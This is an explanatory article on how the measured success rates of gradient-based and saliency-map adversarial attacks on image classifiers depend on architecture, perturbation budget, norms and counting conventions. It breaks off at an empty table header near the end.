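# How success rates of gradient and saliency adversarial attacks vary with model architecture and perturbation budget

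## What an attack's success rate measures

An adversarial attack on an image classifier alters a picture slightly so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that image-recognition networks have this weakness, and add that the change can be too small for a person to see. Researchers usually summarize an attack by its success rate, the share of attacked images on which it reaches its goal. This rate depends on the network, how much the attack may change the picture, what counts as a success and which images are counted, all of which vary between papers.

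### Scores, loss and gradient

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel (red, green and blue) in colour. A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score for each possible class, such as each of the ten digits. A neural network computes these scores through many layers of simple arithmetic, and training sets the weights, which are the constants in that arithmetic. The raw scores, or logits, can be any size, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The class with the highest probability, which also has the highest logit, becomes the label.

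The loss measures how wrong the network is on an image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class, so the loss is about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and about 1.2 at 0.30. Training computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and does the same calculation for the pixels. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has one entry for each value in the image, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Slightly brightening pixels with positive entries or darkening those with negative entries therefore raises the loss.

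Three families of attack recur in the experiments. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel in one step by the full permitted amount, in the direction that raises the loss. Iterative attacks, such as the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent (PGD), take many small steps like this and keep the total change within the limit. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) makes large changes to a few pixels, chosen by their effect on each class output.

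An attack can raise the loss without changing the predicted label. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows two altered versions of one image from a ten-class problem, both within the same perturbation limit. In the first, the loss is 1.196 and the true class has a probability of 30.25%, but the label is still correct because the next most likely class has only 20.24%. In the second, the loss is lower, at 1.057, and the true class has 34.74%, but the label is wrong because another class has 57.45%. An attack that only maximizes the loss can therefore settle on the first version and fail, even though the second is within the same limit.

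### How much the attack may change

The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an attack may change an image. Without a limit, the attack could replace the image with a different one. What a given ε allows depends on the norm used to measure the change. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ budget lets the attack alter the whole image as long as no value changes by more than ε. FGSM and the iterative attacks usually use L∞ budgets, and JSMA uses L0. In colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs, whereas JSMA counts each colour value separately, so one pixel can add three to the total.

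The meaning of a budget also depends on the brightness scale. Image files commonly store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, while many papers divide by 255 and work from 0 to 1. The common budget of 8/255 is eight steps of brightness, or about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. On that scale, 0.1 is 25.5 steps and 0.3 is 76.5 steps, nearly a third of the way from black to white. When no scale is stated, "ε = 0.3" may well be a budget almost ten times as large as "ε = 8".

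Most of the experiments use three image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Each network takes ImageNet photographs at a fixed size, which is 299 × 299 pixels for Inception v3.

| Dataset | Image size | Values per image | Classes | Largest L2 change within an L∞ budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
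| MNIST | 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | 10 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, as Inception v3 takes it | 299 × 299, colour | 268,203 | 1,000 | 16.2 |

The last column is calculated from the fact that if all n values in an image move by ε, the L2 length of the change is ε times the square root of n. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) gives the example of MNIST, where n is 784, so an L∞ budget of ε allows L2 changes of up to 28ε. The same L∞ budget allows much larger L2 changes on a large photograph than on a small digit.

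A network that resists attacks under one norm may not resist them under another. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks under several norms. The network that ranked first against L0 attacks classified none of 1,000 test images correctly under an L∞ budget of 8/255.

### One experiment, several rates

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 images, a network labels 800 correctly before an attack and 200 after it. The attack skips the 200 images the network had already mislabeled. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that altering such an image might even correct the mistake.

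The error rate under attack is the share of all images that the network now gets wrong: 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Robust accuracy is the share of all images that it still gets right, 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. But the attack itself overturned only 600 labels, and it had only 800 correct labels to overturn, so its success rate on initially correct images is 600/800, or 75%. In general:

success rate on initially correct images = 1 − (robust accuracy ÷ clean accuracy)

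where clean accuracy is the accuracy before the attack. Here that is 1 − 0.20/0.80.

When any wrong label will do, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, calculate the success rate as in the 75% example, using only images the network first classified correctly. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, count every image whose label changes, even if the original label was wrong, and divide by all images. On the same 1,000 images, their formula gives 60% if the attack skips the images already misclassified, and up to 80% if it changes each of those to a different wrong label. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, mention in a footnote that papers often, but not always, require the network to have classified the original image correctly.

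Some published success rates are error rates, which also count images the network misclassifies without an attack. Liu and colleagues report a 67.32% success rate for PGD against Swin-L, an ImageNet network, at an L∞ budget of 8/255, but their table lists 21.38% with no attack. Accuracy therefore fell from 78.62% to 32.68%, so PGD overturned about 58% of the initially correct predictions, roughly nine points less than the reported rate. The gap is larger for less accurate classifiers. A network that misclassifies half its images would show a 50% success rate for an attack that does nothing.

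### What counts as reaching the goal

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, and some labels are much harder to reach than others. Carlini and Wagner tried several candidate versions of their attack on 1,000 MNIST images. Against the same network, one version succeeded on 80% of the images when the target was the easiest wrong digit, 44% when it was chosen at random, and 18% when it was the hardest.

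The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks matters most on ImageNet, which has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. As Wiyatno and colleagues remark, an untargeted attack counts as fully successful if it makes the network confuse the two, although a person might make the same mistake. The choice of which images to count can also change the success rate. Dong and colleagues divide targeted successes by all the test images, including those the network already misclassified before the attack.

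An attack's success rate also depends on its access to the network. A white-box attack computes its changes with the gradients of the model it attacks. A transfer attack computes them on one model and tries the results on another. This works surprisingly often, but the success rate then depends on both models. Djilani and colleagues report that the success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target was an ImageNet model with a defence from 2020. Such a low transfer rate does not show how well the target would resist a white-box attack. White-box attacks use more information about the target and should normally succeed more often, so if a transfer attack does better, the white-box attack has probably malfunctioned.

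An attack may work within a fixed budget, or it may look for the smallest change that succeeds. With no cap on the change, the second kind can often reach 100%, and its success rate then carries very little information. Carlini and colleagues advise reporting the size of the change in that case. An attack of this kind succeeds at budget ε on every image where the smallest change it found is no larger than ε, so one run gives the whole curve of success against budget without a separate test at each budget.

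Success rates can rise steeply with the perturbation budget. Against a CIFAR-10 network that was adversarially trained (trained on adversarial examples generated during training), Liu and colleagues report PGD success rates of 31.53% at an L∞ budget of 4/255, 56.55% at 8/255, 78.79% at 12/255 and 99.43% at 24/255. These are presumably error rates over all images, like those in the ImageNet table, but the increase is far too large to result from how successes were counted.

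Curves for different networks can also cross, so the network that is more robust at one budget can be less robust at another. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defended networks moved at least five places in the ranking.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack is easy to verify by running the model on the altered image and checking that the label is wrong. A failed attack shows only that one search, with one set of settings, found no such image. Testing every possible change is infeasible. If each of the 784 values in an MNIST image can go up by one step out of 255, go down by one, or stay the same, there are already 3 to the power of 784 candidates, a number with 375 digits. Djilani and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy under the usual norms is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known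 method stays fast as the problem grows.

An attack gives an upper bound on robustness. If it leaves 40% of the test images correctly labelled, true robust accuracy on those images is at most 40%, and a stronger attack may lower that bound. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no adversarial example exists within a given budget. According to *RobustBench* (2020), these lower bounds often underestimate robustness by a wide margin, especially for models trained without certification in mind.

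The results of Liu and colleagues on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network show how stronger attacks lower the upper bound on robust accuracy at the same L∞ budget of 8/255. PGD caused errors on 56.55% of the test images and the Carlini and Wagner attack on 56.28%. Only PGD fooled the network on 1.84% of the test set, and only the other attack did on 1.57%, so an attacker who can use both succeeds on 58.12%. Counting image by image is the right way to measure the worst case, which is why *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) recommends keeping the strongest attack on each image and then computing the rate. The new attack that Liu and colleagues propose reached 58.79% by itself. With no change to the network, the upper bound thus fell from 43.45% with PGD to 41.88% with both attacks and 41.21% with the new one.

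Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST is a more extreme example. One version, which compared the softmax probability of the target class with that of its strongest rival, succeeded only 18% of the time against the hardest targets. When they compared logits instead, the success rate was 100% for the easiest, random and hardest targets. Taken alone, the 18% figure would have made the network seem more resistant than it was.

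A high robust accuracy can therefore come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and Scionis and colleagues stress that readers cannot tell which from the figure alone. A common cause of weak attacks is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients do not lead to adversarial examples that exist near the input. An attack that follows those gradients fails, but one that gets its direction from another source, such as a second network, may still succeed.

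## The fast gradient sign method on softmax, maxout and radial basis networks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and proposed that it works because neural networks respond almost linearly to small changes in an image. They reported error rates under attack from 55.4% to 99.9%. The lowest was for a radial basis network, the only model in the group that is far from linear.

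### Deriving the step

Let J(x) be the loss on an image x with its true label, and let g be the gradient of J with respect to the n values in the image. For a small change η, the loss is approximately

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

An L∞ budget lets each ηᵢ take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do, so the attack can maximize each term separately. The term gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. The best change under the approximation is therefore

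η = ε · sign(g)

This takes a single gradient calculation and raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values |gᵢ|. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that the same reasoning under an L2 budget gives a step along g itself.

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget, for large ε as well as small. The model separates two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, using a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x + b. Its loss, log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), rises as y(w·x + b) falls, and the perturbation that lowers this quantity most is η = −εy · sign(w). FGSM takes exactly this step because the gradient of the loss is −y·w times a positive number. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error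 rate from 1.6% to 99%.

With ten classes the step is no longer exact, because the loss depends on ten scores, each with its own weights, and usually no single change lines up with all of them.

### Many small changes add up

If the n weights have average magnitude m, the FGSM step shifts the weighted sum by εmn. With n = 784, m = 0.01 and ε = 0.25, the shift is 1.96, which in logistic regression is enough to overturn any correct prediction with a probability below about 88%. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random, the typical shift is 0.25 × 0.01 × √784 = 0.07, which is 28 times smaller.

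Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that m shrinks as the number of pixels n grows, so vulnerability increases more slowly than the proportional growth the formula seems to imply. Networks are normally initialized with smaller weights when a unit has more inputs, to keep its output at the same scale. The typical weight then shrinks like 1/√n, and the shift grows like ε√n. Going from the 784 values of an MNIST digit to the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 picture would raise the shift in the example from 1.96 to 7.68 with fixed weights, but only to 3.88 with shrinking ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n growth for a wide class of untrained networks and found in experiments that it largely persisted after training, although strong regularization could remove it.

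*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) raises a more basic objection, which is that a shift matters only relative to the score it has to overturn, and that score can also grow with n. Tanay and Griffin enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the digits to be misclassified took an L2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. This is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the digits were no easier to attack with fifty times as many pixels.

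They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier used only the right half, so any change large enough to flip its label was also obvious to a person. Linearity explains how small changes add up, but whether they add up to enough to flip the label depends on how far the images lie from the boundary between classes.

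### The error rates of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked several kinds of classifier. Shallow softmax is logistic regression extended to ten classes, with no hidden layers. Each unit in a maxout network computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. The MP-DBM is a generative model that learns both what digit images look like and how to label them.

| Classifier | Dataset | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence on mistakes |
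|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MP-DBM | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not reported |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not reported |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow radial basis network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These figures are error rates, not success rates on images the model initially classified correctly. The difference is small for the MP-DBM, which has a clean error of 0.88%, and for maxout networks, at around 1%. The paper gives no clean error for the radial basis network, so its 55.4% error rate cannot be converted to a success rate.

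Averaging twelve networks gave almost no protection. Attacking the whole ensemble produced slightly more errors than the attack on a single maxout network, and the ensemble still misclassified 87.9% of the examples computed on just one of the twelve.

The two values of ε are on different scales. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, eight times the now common budget of 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or blank, and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

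Before reaching the network, the CIFAR-10 pictures went through global contrast normalization, which evens out contrast between pictures, and ZCA whitening, which removes correlations between pixels (*Maxout Networks*, 2013). The resulting values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and each one mixes information from many original pixels. A change of 0.1 is therefore a fifth of a standard deviation in the transformed data and doesn't correspond to a fixed number of brightness steps, so the table does not show that the CIFAR-10 network was fooled by an attack less than half as large.

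The same paper uses a third scale in its well-known ImageNet demonstration against GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. The demonstration used ε = 0.007, which equals one brightness step after GoogLeNet converts the pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, one step is about 0.004.

### Why one step can be enough

FGSM computes the gradient only at the original image, so its single step may fail unless the network is locally linear, meaning that the gradient stays roughly constant over the full distance. Maxout and ReLU networks are built from piecewise linear units, which designers prefer because they are easy to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved one digit image along the FGSM direction, a maxout network's logits changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε.

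*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved a version of the claim for networks with random weights. The proof uses an input with d values, scaled to length √d. With high probability, the network's output and the length of its gradient are both around 1, however large d is. The curvature, which measures how fast the gradient turns, is about 1/√d. The gradient therefore barely changes over any distance much shorter than √d, and a step of constant length along it is enough to flip the sign of the output. As d grows, the length of that step relative to the input's length shrinks like 1/√d.

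In simulations of networks with one hidden layer, a single gradient step flipped every sample once there were more than about 50 inputs and 50 hidden units. The success rate also reached 100% for networks with up to six hidden layers, at larger sizes. The proof shows that one-step attacks can succeed without any flaw learned from data, but it does not cover trained networks, and the step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign.

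Linearity is a less convincing explanation of why adversarial examples exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) cites work showing that some adversarial examples violate the local linear approximation and that less linear classifiers are not more robust.

The radial basis network scores a class by how close the image lies to a stored centre, and the score falls towards zero in every direction away from that centre. If FGSM relies on linearity, it should do badly on this network. It did do worse here than on any other model in the table, but it still caused errors on more than half the images.

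The larger difference was in confidence, which averaged 60.6% on clean images and 1.2% on mistakes. A softmax over ten classes always gives its top class at least 10%, so scores this low amount to rejecting every digit. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune" in the sense that their confidence is low when they are fooled. A system that rejected low-confidence answers would probably have caught most of the errors, all of which count toward the error rate.

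Transfer attacks also fit the linear explanation of adversarial examples. When adversarial examples computed from a maxout network fooled both that network and a shallow softmax network, the two predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The same comparison with a shallow radial basis network gave 54.3%.

The radial basis network's 55.4% error rate may understate its vulnerability, because FGSM is the best attack only if the loss is linear and is weaker on a strongly curved model. The experiment did not include an iterative attack, which might have found many more errors. The design also did not scale to deep networks, since those with enough curvature to resist the attack had high training error.

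### Kernel machines under iterative attack

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested close relatives of the radial basis network with stronger attacks that were unavailable in 2014. A kernel machine measures an image's similarity to every training image, multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds up the results. The Gaussian kernel measures similarity as exp(−distance²/(2σ²)) and the Laplacian kernel as exp(−distance/σ), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. They trained machines of both types with three losses, giving kernel ridge regression, support vector machines (SVMs) and kernel logistic regression.

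Their PGD attack took 100 steps. To check for gradient masking, they also ran SPSA, which estimates the model's gradient without computing it directly. SPSA shifts the image in random directions and their opposites, then compares the loss at each pair of points. The following robust accuracies are for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under SPSA |
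|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 (large convolutional network) | 93.57% | 0.02% | – |
| LeNet-5 (small convolutional network) | 90.54% | 26.88% | – |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.62% | 50.67% | 77.25% |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.26% | 66.33% | 78.63% |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.01% | 69.11% | 82.87% |
| Gaussian logistic regression | 86.95% | 72.30% | 78.51% |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.18% | 73.03% | 77.93% |

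None of these classifiers had adversarial training. The kernel machines still classified between half and three quarters of the test images correctly at a perturbation budget that reduced the WideResNet's accuracy to almost zero. The pattern is weaker on harder data. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, one Gaussian kernel machine's accuracy fell from only 62.56% before the attack to 34.44% at the same budget.

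SPSA did less damage than PGD to every kernel machine in the table, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models do not mask their gradients. But SPSA may have done less damage only because its gradient estimates were crude, each using 16 or 32 random directions in a space of 784 dimensions, which weakens that inference. They also list as a limitation that attacks tuned for neural networks may overstate the robustness of kernel machines, though they consider this unlikely.

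The study's most striking result warrants more caution. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, Gaussian logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy at a budget of 40/255. An adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0%, but it had been trained with a budget of only 16/255. The paper tabulates no SPSA result for Gaussian logistic regression on KMNIST, and it reports a neighbouring figure, for the Gaussian SVM, as 16.2% in the text but 3.89% in a table.

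Random feature classifiers did have masked gradients. These models approximate a kernel with a fixed number of randomly chosen waves, which saves comparing each image with the whole training set. PGD greatly understated the vulnerability of the Laplacian version on KMNIST. Accuracy was 89.43% before any attack, 84.62% under PGD at 8/255 and 30.12% under SPSA with the same budget, so PGD succeeded on about 5% of the initially correct images and SPSA on about 66%. At 20/255, accuracy was 81.08% under PGD and 8.55% under SPSA.

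Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the Cauchy distribution from which the Laplacian version draws its wave frequencies, which produces some extremely high values. Such rapid waves would add fine ripples to the loss, making the exact gradient at a point a poor guide to the broader slope. Gaussian random features have fewer extreme frequencies and showed no such reversal. On Fashion-MNIST at 8/255, they kept 42.91% accuracy under PGD and 49.19% under SPSA.

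Rougher kernels also kept more accuracy under PGD on three of the four datasets in the study. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, had already found that the kernel width of a Gaussian SVM determines whether gradient-descent attacks succeed, with an abrupt transition between success and failure. Either result could mean that rougher models have fewer adversarial examples nearby, or that gradient attacks are worse at finding them.

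### A maxout network trained on FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues also used FGSM for adversarial training. They trained a larger maxout network on MNIST with a loss that weighted clean images and FGSM examples equally, and recomputed the FGSM examples as the network changed. Its error rate on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for a maxout network without this training. A network trained instead on images with each pixel randomly moved up or down by ε still had an error rate of 86.2%.

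Adversarial examples computed on the original network gave the adversarially trained network an error rate of 19.6%, while examples computed on the adversarially trained network gave the original an error rate of 40.9%. The adversarially trained network made slightly more mistakes on the transferred examples than on those computed from its own gradients, although a white-box attack should normally cause more errors than a transfer attack.

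A gap of 1.7 points is about 170 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. The choice of test images probably doesn't explain a gap that large, but it comes from a single pair of networks, and another training run might reverse it. The gap does show that the network's own gradient step fails on some images that have an adversarial example within the budget. The cause could be mild gradient masking, which single-step training is known to produce, or the ordinary imprecision of one step on a curved loss.

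The small gap also does not show that the network is robust. Both attacks take one step, so they can miss the same adversarial examples. Their combined effect is unknown because the paper does not report how much the two sets of mistakes overlap. An attacker using both methods would cause an error rate of 19.6% if one set contains the other, and 37.5% if the sets do not overlap. Bubeck and colleagues note that later work found models trained this way to be vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

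## The saliency map attack on handwritten digits

JSMA concentrates its change on a few pixels instead of spreading it over the whole image as FGSM does. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the attack and reported that 97.10% of attempts made the classifier read an MNIST digit as a chosen wrong one. JSMA was too slow to run on ImageNet, so a well-known comparison lists its success rate there as 0%.

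### From class scores to a saliency map

FGSM uses only the gradient of the loss, while JSMA uses the Jacobian, a table of how each class output responds to each pixel. The entry for class j and pixel i is the rate at which the logit Z_j changes as the pixel xᵢ gets brighter. For an MNIST network with ten classes and 784 input pixels, the Jacobian has 7,840 entries.

Given a target class t, JSMA reduces the ten entries for each pixel to two numbers:

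αᵢ = ∂Z_t/∂xᵢ

βᵢ = the sum of ∂Z_j/∂xᵢ over every other class j

Brightening a pixel helps the attack if it raises the target class's logit (α > 0) and lowers the sum of the other logits (β < 0). The pixel's saliency score is α × |β| if both conditions hold and zero otherwise. To attack by darkening pixels, JSMA reverses both conditions.

Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues score pairs of pixels using the sum of their α values and the sum of their β values. In their example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. The first fails alone because it slightly raises the other classes' outputs, and the second fails because it slightly lowers the target class's output. The pair has α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which meet both conditions and give a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

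Papernot and colleagues used logits because the softmax produces extreme derivatives. Using logits also makes the pair search necessary. Probabilities add up to 1, so the other classes lose whatever the target gains, and β is exactly −α. The score of a pair would then be (α₁ + α₂)², and the best pair would be the two pixels with the largest α. Logits have no fixed sum, so the attack has to compare pairs.

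### The steps and the stopping rules

Each step of the attack on MNIST works as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian for the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still available and pick the best.
3. Change both pixels by θ.
4. Remove either pixel from the search if it is now fully black or fully white.

The attack stops when the network outputs the target label, the pixel budget runs out or no pixels remain to change. The budget Υ is the percentage of pixels that may change. The attack changes two pixels per step, so it can take at most 784 × Υ/200 steps, rounded down. At Υ = 14.5%, this allows 56 steps, or 112 pixels.

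Papernot and colleagues set θ to +1. Because pixel values run from 0 to 1, each chosen pixel becomes fully white in one step and is then removed from the search, so the attack never undoes a bad choice. Papernot and colleagues found that smaller values of θ required changing more pixels.

*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) found that smaller steps can still reduce the total change, using a variant of JSMA on MNIST. Full steps changed 14.9 pixels on average, with an L2 length of 3.04. With steps of 0.1 and a cap of 0.5 on each pixel, the attack changed 31.5 pixels, but the L2 length fell to 1.71. Success fell from 100% to 98.2%.

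### The 270,000 attempts on LeNet

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet that had 99.41% accuracy on the MNIST test set. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to make the network classify every image as each of the nine other digits, with θ = +1 and Υ = 14.5%. Of these 270,000 targeted attempts, 97.10% succeeded. The success rates for the three sets were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, so images from the training set were about as easy to attack as new ones. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

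This rate is not directly comparable with the FGSM error rates on MNIST at ε = 0.25. JSMA had to make the model output a particular digit, which is harder than causing any error, but it could change a pixel by up to 1, four times as much as FGSM could.

The budget was set at 14.5% because larger budgets barely increased the success rate in the experiment. Below such a plateau, success can depend heavily on the budget. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) reports that targeted JSMA attacks on a wide residual network succeeded 33% of the time when 1% of pixels could change, 58% at 2%, 81% at 3%, 86% at 4% and 89% at 5%. These figures come from only ten source images, each attacked towards every wrong class. With 100 source images, the rate at 1% was 28.4%.

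JSMA cannot undo a choice, so a poor early pair of pixels can make an attempt fail however many pixels are left. The plateau therefore does not show that the remaining 2.9% of attempts were impossible.

Darkening pixels instead of brightening them succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing ink leaves the network less information. Another likely reason is that most of an MNIST image is already black, so there are few pixels to darken. But when Wiyatno and Xu set no pixel limit and counted only the easiest target for each image, darkening succeeded on 100% of MNIST images and changed 16.9 pixels on average, compared with 17.9 for brightening.

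Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to change into other digits, while images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to change. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy to reach, while 1 and 7 were very hard. This fits an attack that can only add ink, since extra strokes can make a 1 look more like an 8 but cannot remove the loops of an 8. Hard pairs needed more pixels mainly to leave the original class. After that, reaching the target took about as many pixels as it did for easy pairs.

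Papernot and colleagues also proposed a way to predict this difficulty without running the attack. Their "adversarial distance" is one minus the share of saliency scores that are above zero at the first step, and they suggested measuring a network's robustness by the minimum distance over many images and targets. However, the measure depends entirely on gradients, so if gradient masking makes them all zero, every score is zero and the distance is 1, its maximum, even if adversarial examples exist nearby.

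In a preliminary test of adversarial training, researchers added 18,000 JSMA examples to the training set and attacked the new network 9,000 times. The attack's success rate fell by 7.2%, but it still succeeded in most attempts. The average share of pixels changed rose by 37.5%.

### Whether people could still read the digits

An adversarial digit matters little if people also misread it, so Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them whether each image showed a digit and which one. The participants correctly identified 95.3% of unaltered digits. For altered digits, their accuracy was about 90% when no more than 14.29% of the pixels had changed, and 71% above that threshold.

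The threshold is exactly 112 of 784 pixels, the most that the attack could change with Υ = 14.5%. All the successful examples in the main experiment were therefore within the range that people could usually read, and the average one changed far fewer pixels.

The test does not support the paper's further conclusion that people cannot perceive the changes. Participants said which digit they saw, not whether it looked altered, and bright specks on a black background are easy to notice.

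### Why the pair search fails on large photographs

A 28 × 28 image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, few enough for Papernot and colleagues to produce each example in under a second. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 colour values, has about 4.7 million pairs. For a 299 × 299 colour image, Carlini and Wagner estimate that each step takes about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations. Changing 1% of the values in such an image would take more than 1,300 steps.

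Carlini and Wagner found that JSMA's success rate fell sharply without the pair search, so they recorded it as always failing on ImageNet. That 0% doesn't measure whether Inception v3 resists changes to a few pixels, and their own L0 attack succeeded on every image. *AutoAdversary* (2022), a paper on attacks that change few pixels, leaves JSMA out of its ImageNet comparison because it takes too much computation.

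Carlini and Wagner also report 0% success on ImageNet for the version of JSMA that uses softmax probabilities. That version can find its best pair of pixels by ranking them individually, so the computationally intensive search was avoidable. Their result does not show whether the attack would have succeeded if it had used ranking.

Norton and Qi (2017) developed an early shortcut for JSMA while building *Adversarial-Playground*, a web tool that had to produce adversarial digits while the user waited. Their version ranks pixels by their effect on the target class and considers only pairs with one pixel from the top k. On the MNIST test set, it succeeded about as often as JSMA and ran almost twice as fast. If k is a fixed percentage of the pixels, as in their experiments, the number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of pixels. Using the top 10% would cut the work on a large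 photograph by only about a factor of ten.

### Maximal, Weighted and Taylor JSMA

Wiyatno and Xu changed how JSMA chooses pixels so that it no longer needs a target class. Their non-targeted version lowers the true class's score until another class scores higher. At each step, Maximal JSMA considers every class and both brightening and darkening pixels, then makes the change with the highest saliency score.

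On Wiyatno and Xu's MNIST network, Maximal JSMA changed 14.1 pixels on average, while the original JSMA changed 17.9. On CIFAR-10 the original changed fewer colour values, 15.5 against 19.1. Every success rate was 100% because the attacks had no pixel limit. The original also had an advantage, since Wiyatno and Xu ran it against every wrong class and kept the best result. These figures and the earlier darkening result come from networks trained to reproduce another network's output probabilities. Wiyatno and Xu found that this training made little difference to the attacks.

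The version that uses logits has a different problem. Carlini and Wagner point out that it gives every class equal importance, even those with almost no chance of becoming the label. If brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 but raises the least likely class's logit by 15, that pixel fails the test. In Wiyatno and Xu's experiments on MNIST, the attack that brightens pixels changed an average of 52.0 pixels for the easiest target when it used logits, about three times as many as when it used probabilities.

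Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, addressed this by giving each class a weight. The rate at which the logarithm of the target's probability F_t rises with pixel i is

(1 − F_t) · ∂Z_t/∂xᵢ − the sum of F_k · ∂Z_k/∂xᵢ over every other class k

The formula already multiplies each competing class's derivative by that class's probability. Weighted JSMA therefore uses the sum in the second term as its β. If three classes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, and the second is the target, the first class's derivative gets fifty times as much weight as the third's. A class with zero probability contributes nothing to the sum.

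Taylor JSMA also multiplies each derivative by 1 − xᵢ, which is how much the pixel can still brighten, so a derivative at a pixel with brightness 0.9 counts a tenth as much as the same derivative at a black pixel.

Combey and colleagues tested these attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the success rates are for targeted attacks that changed at most 112 values per image, on test images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The GTSRB attacks were untargeted, used the first 1,000 test images and changed at most 3.7% of the colour values.

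| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Average values changed when successful |
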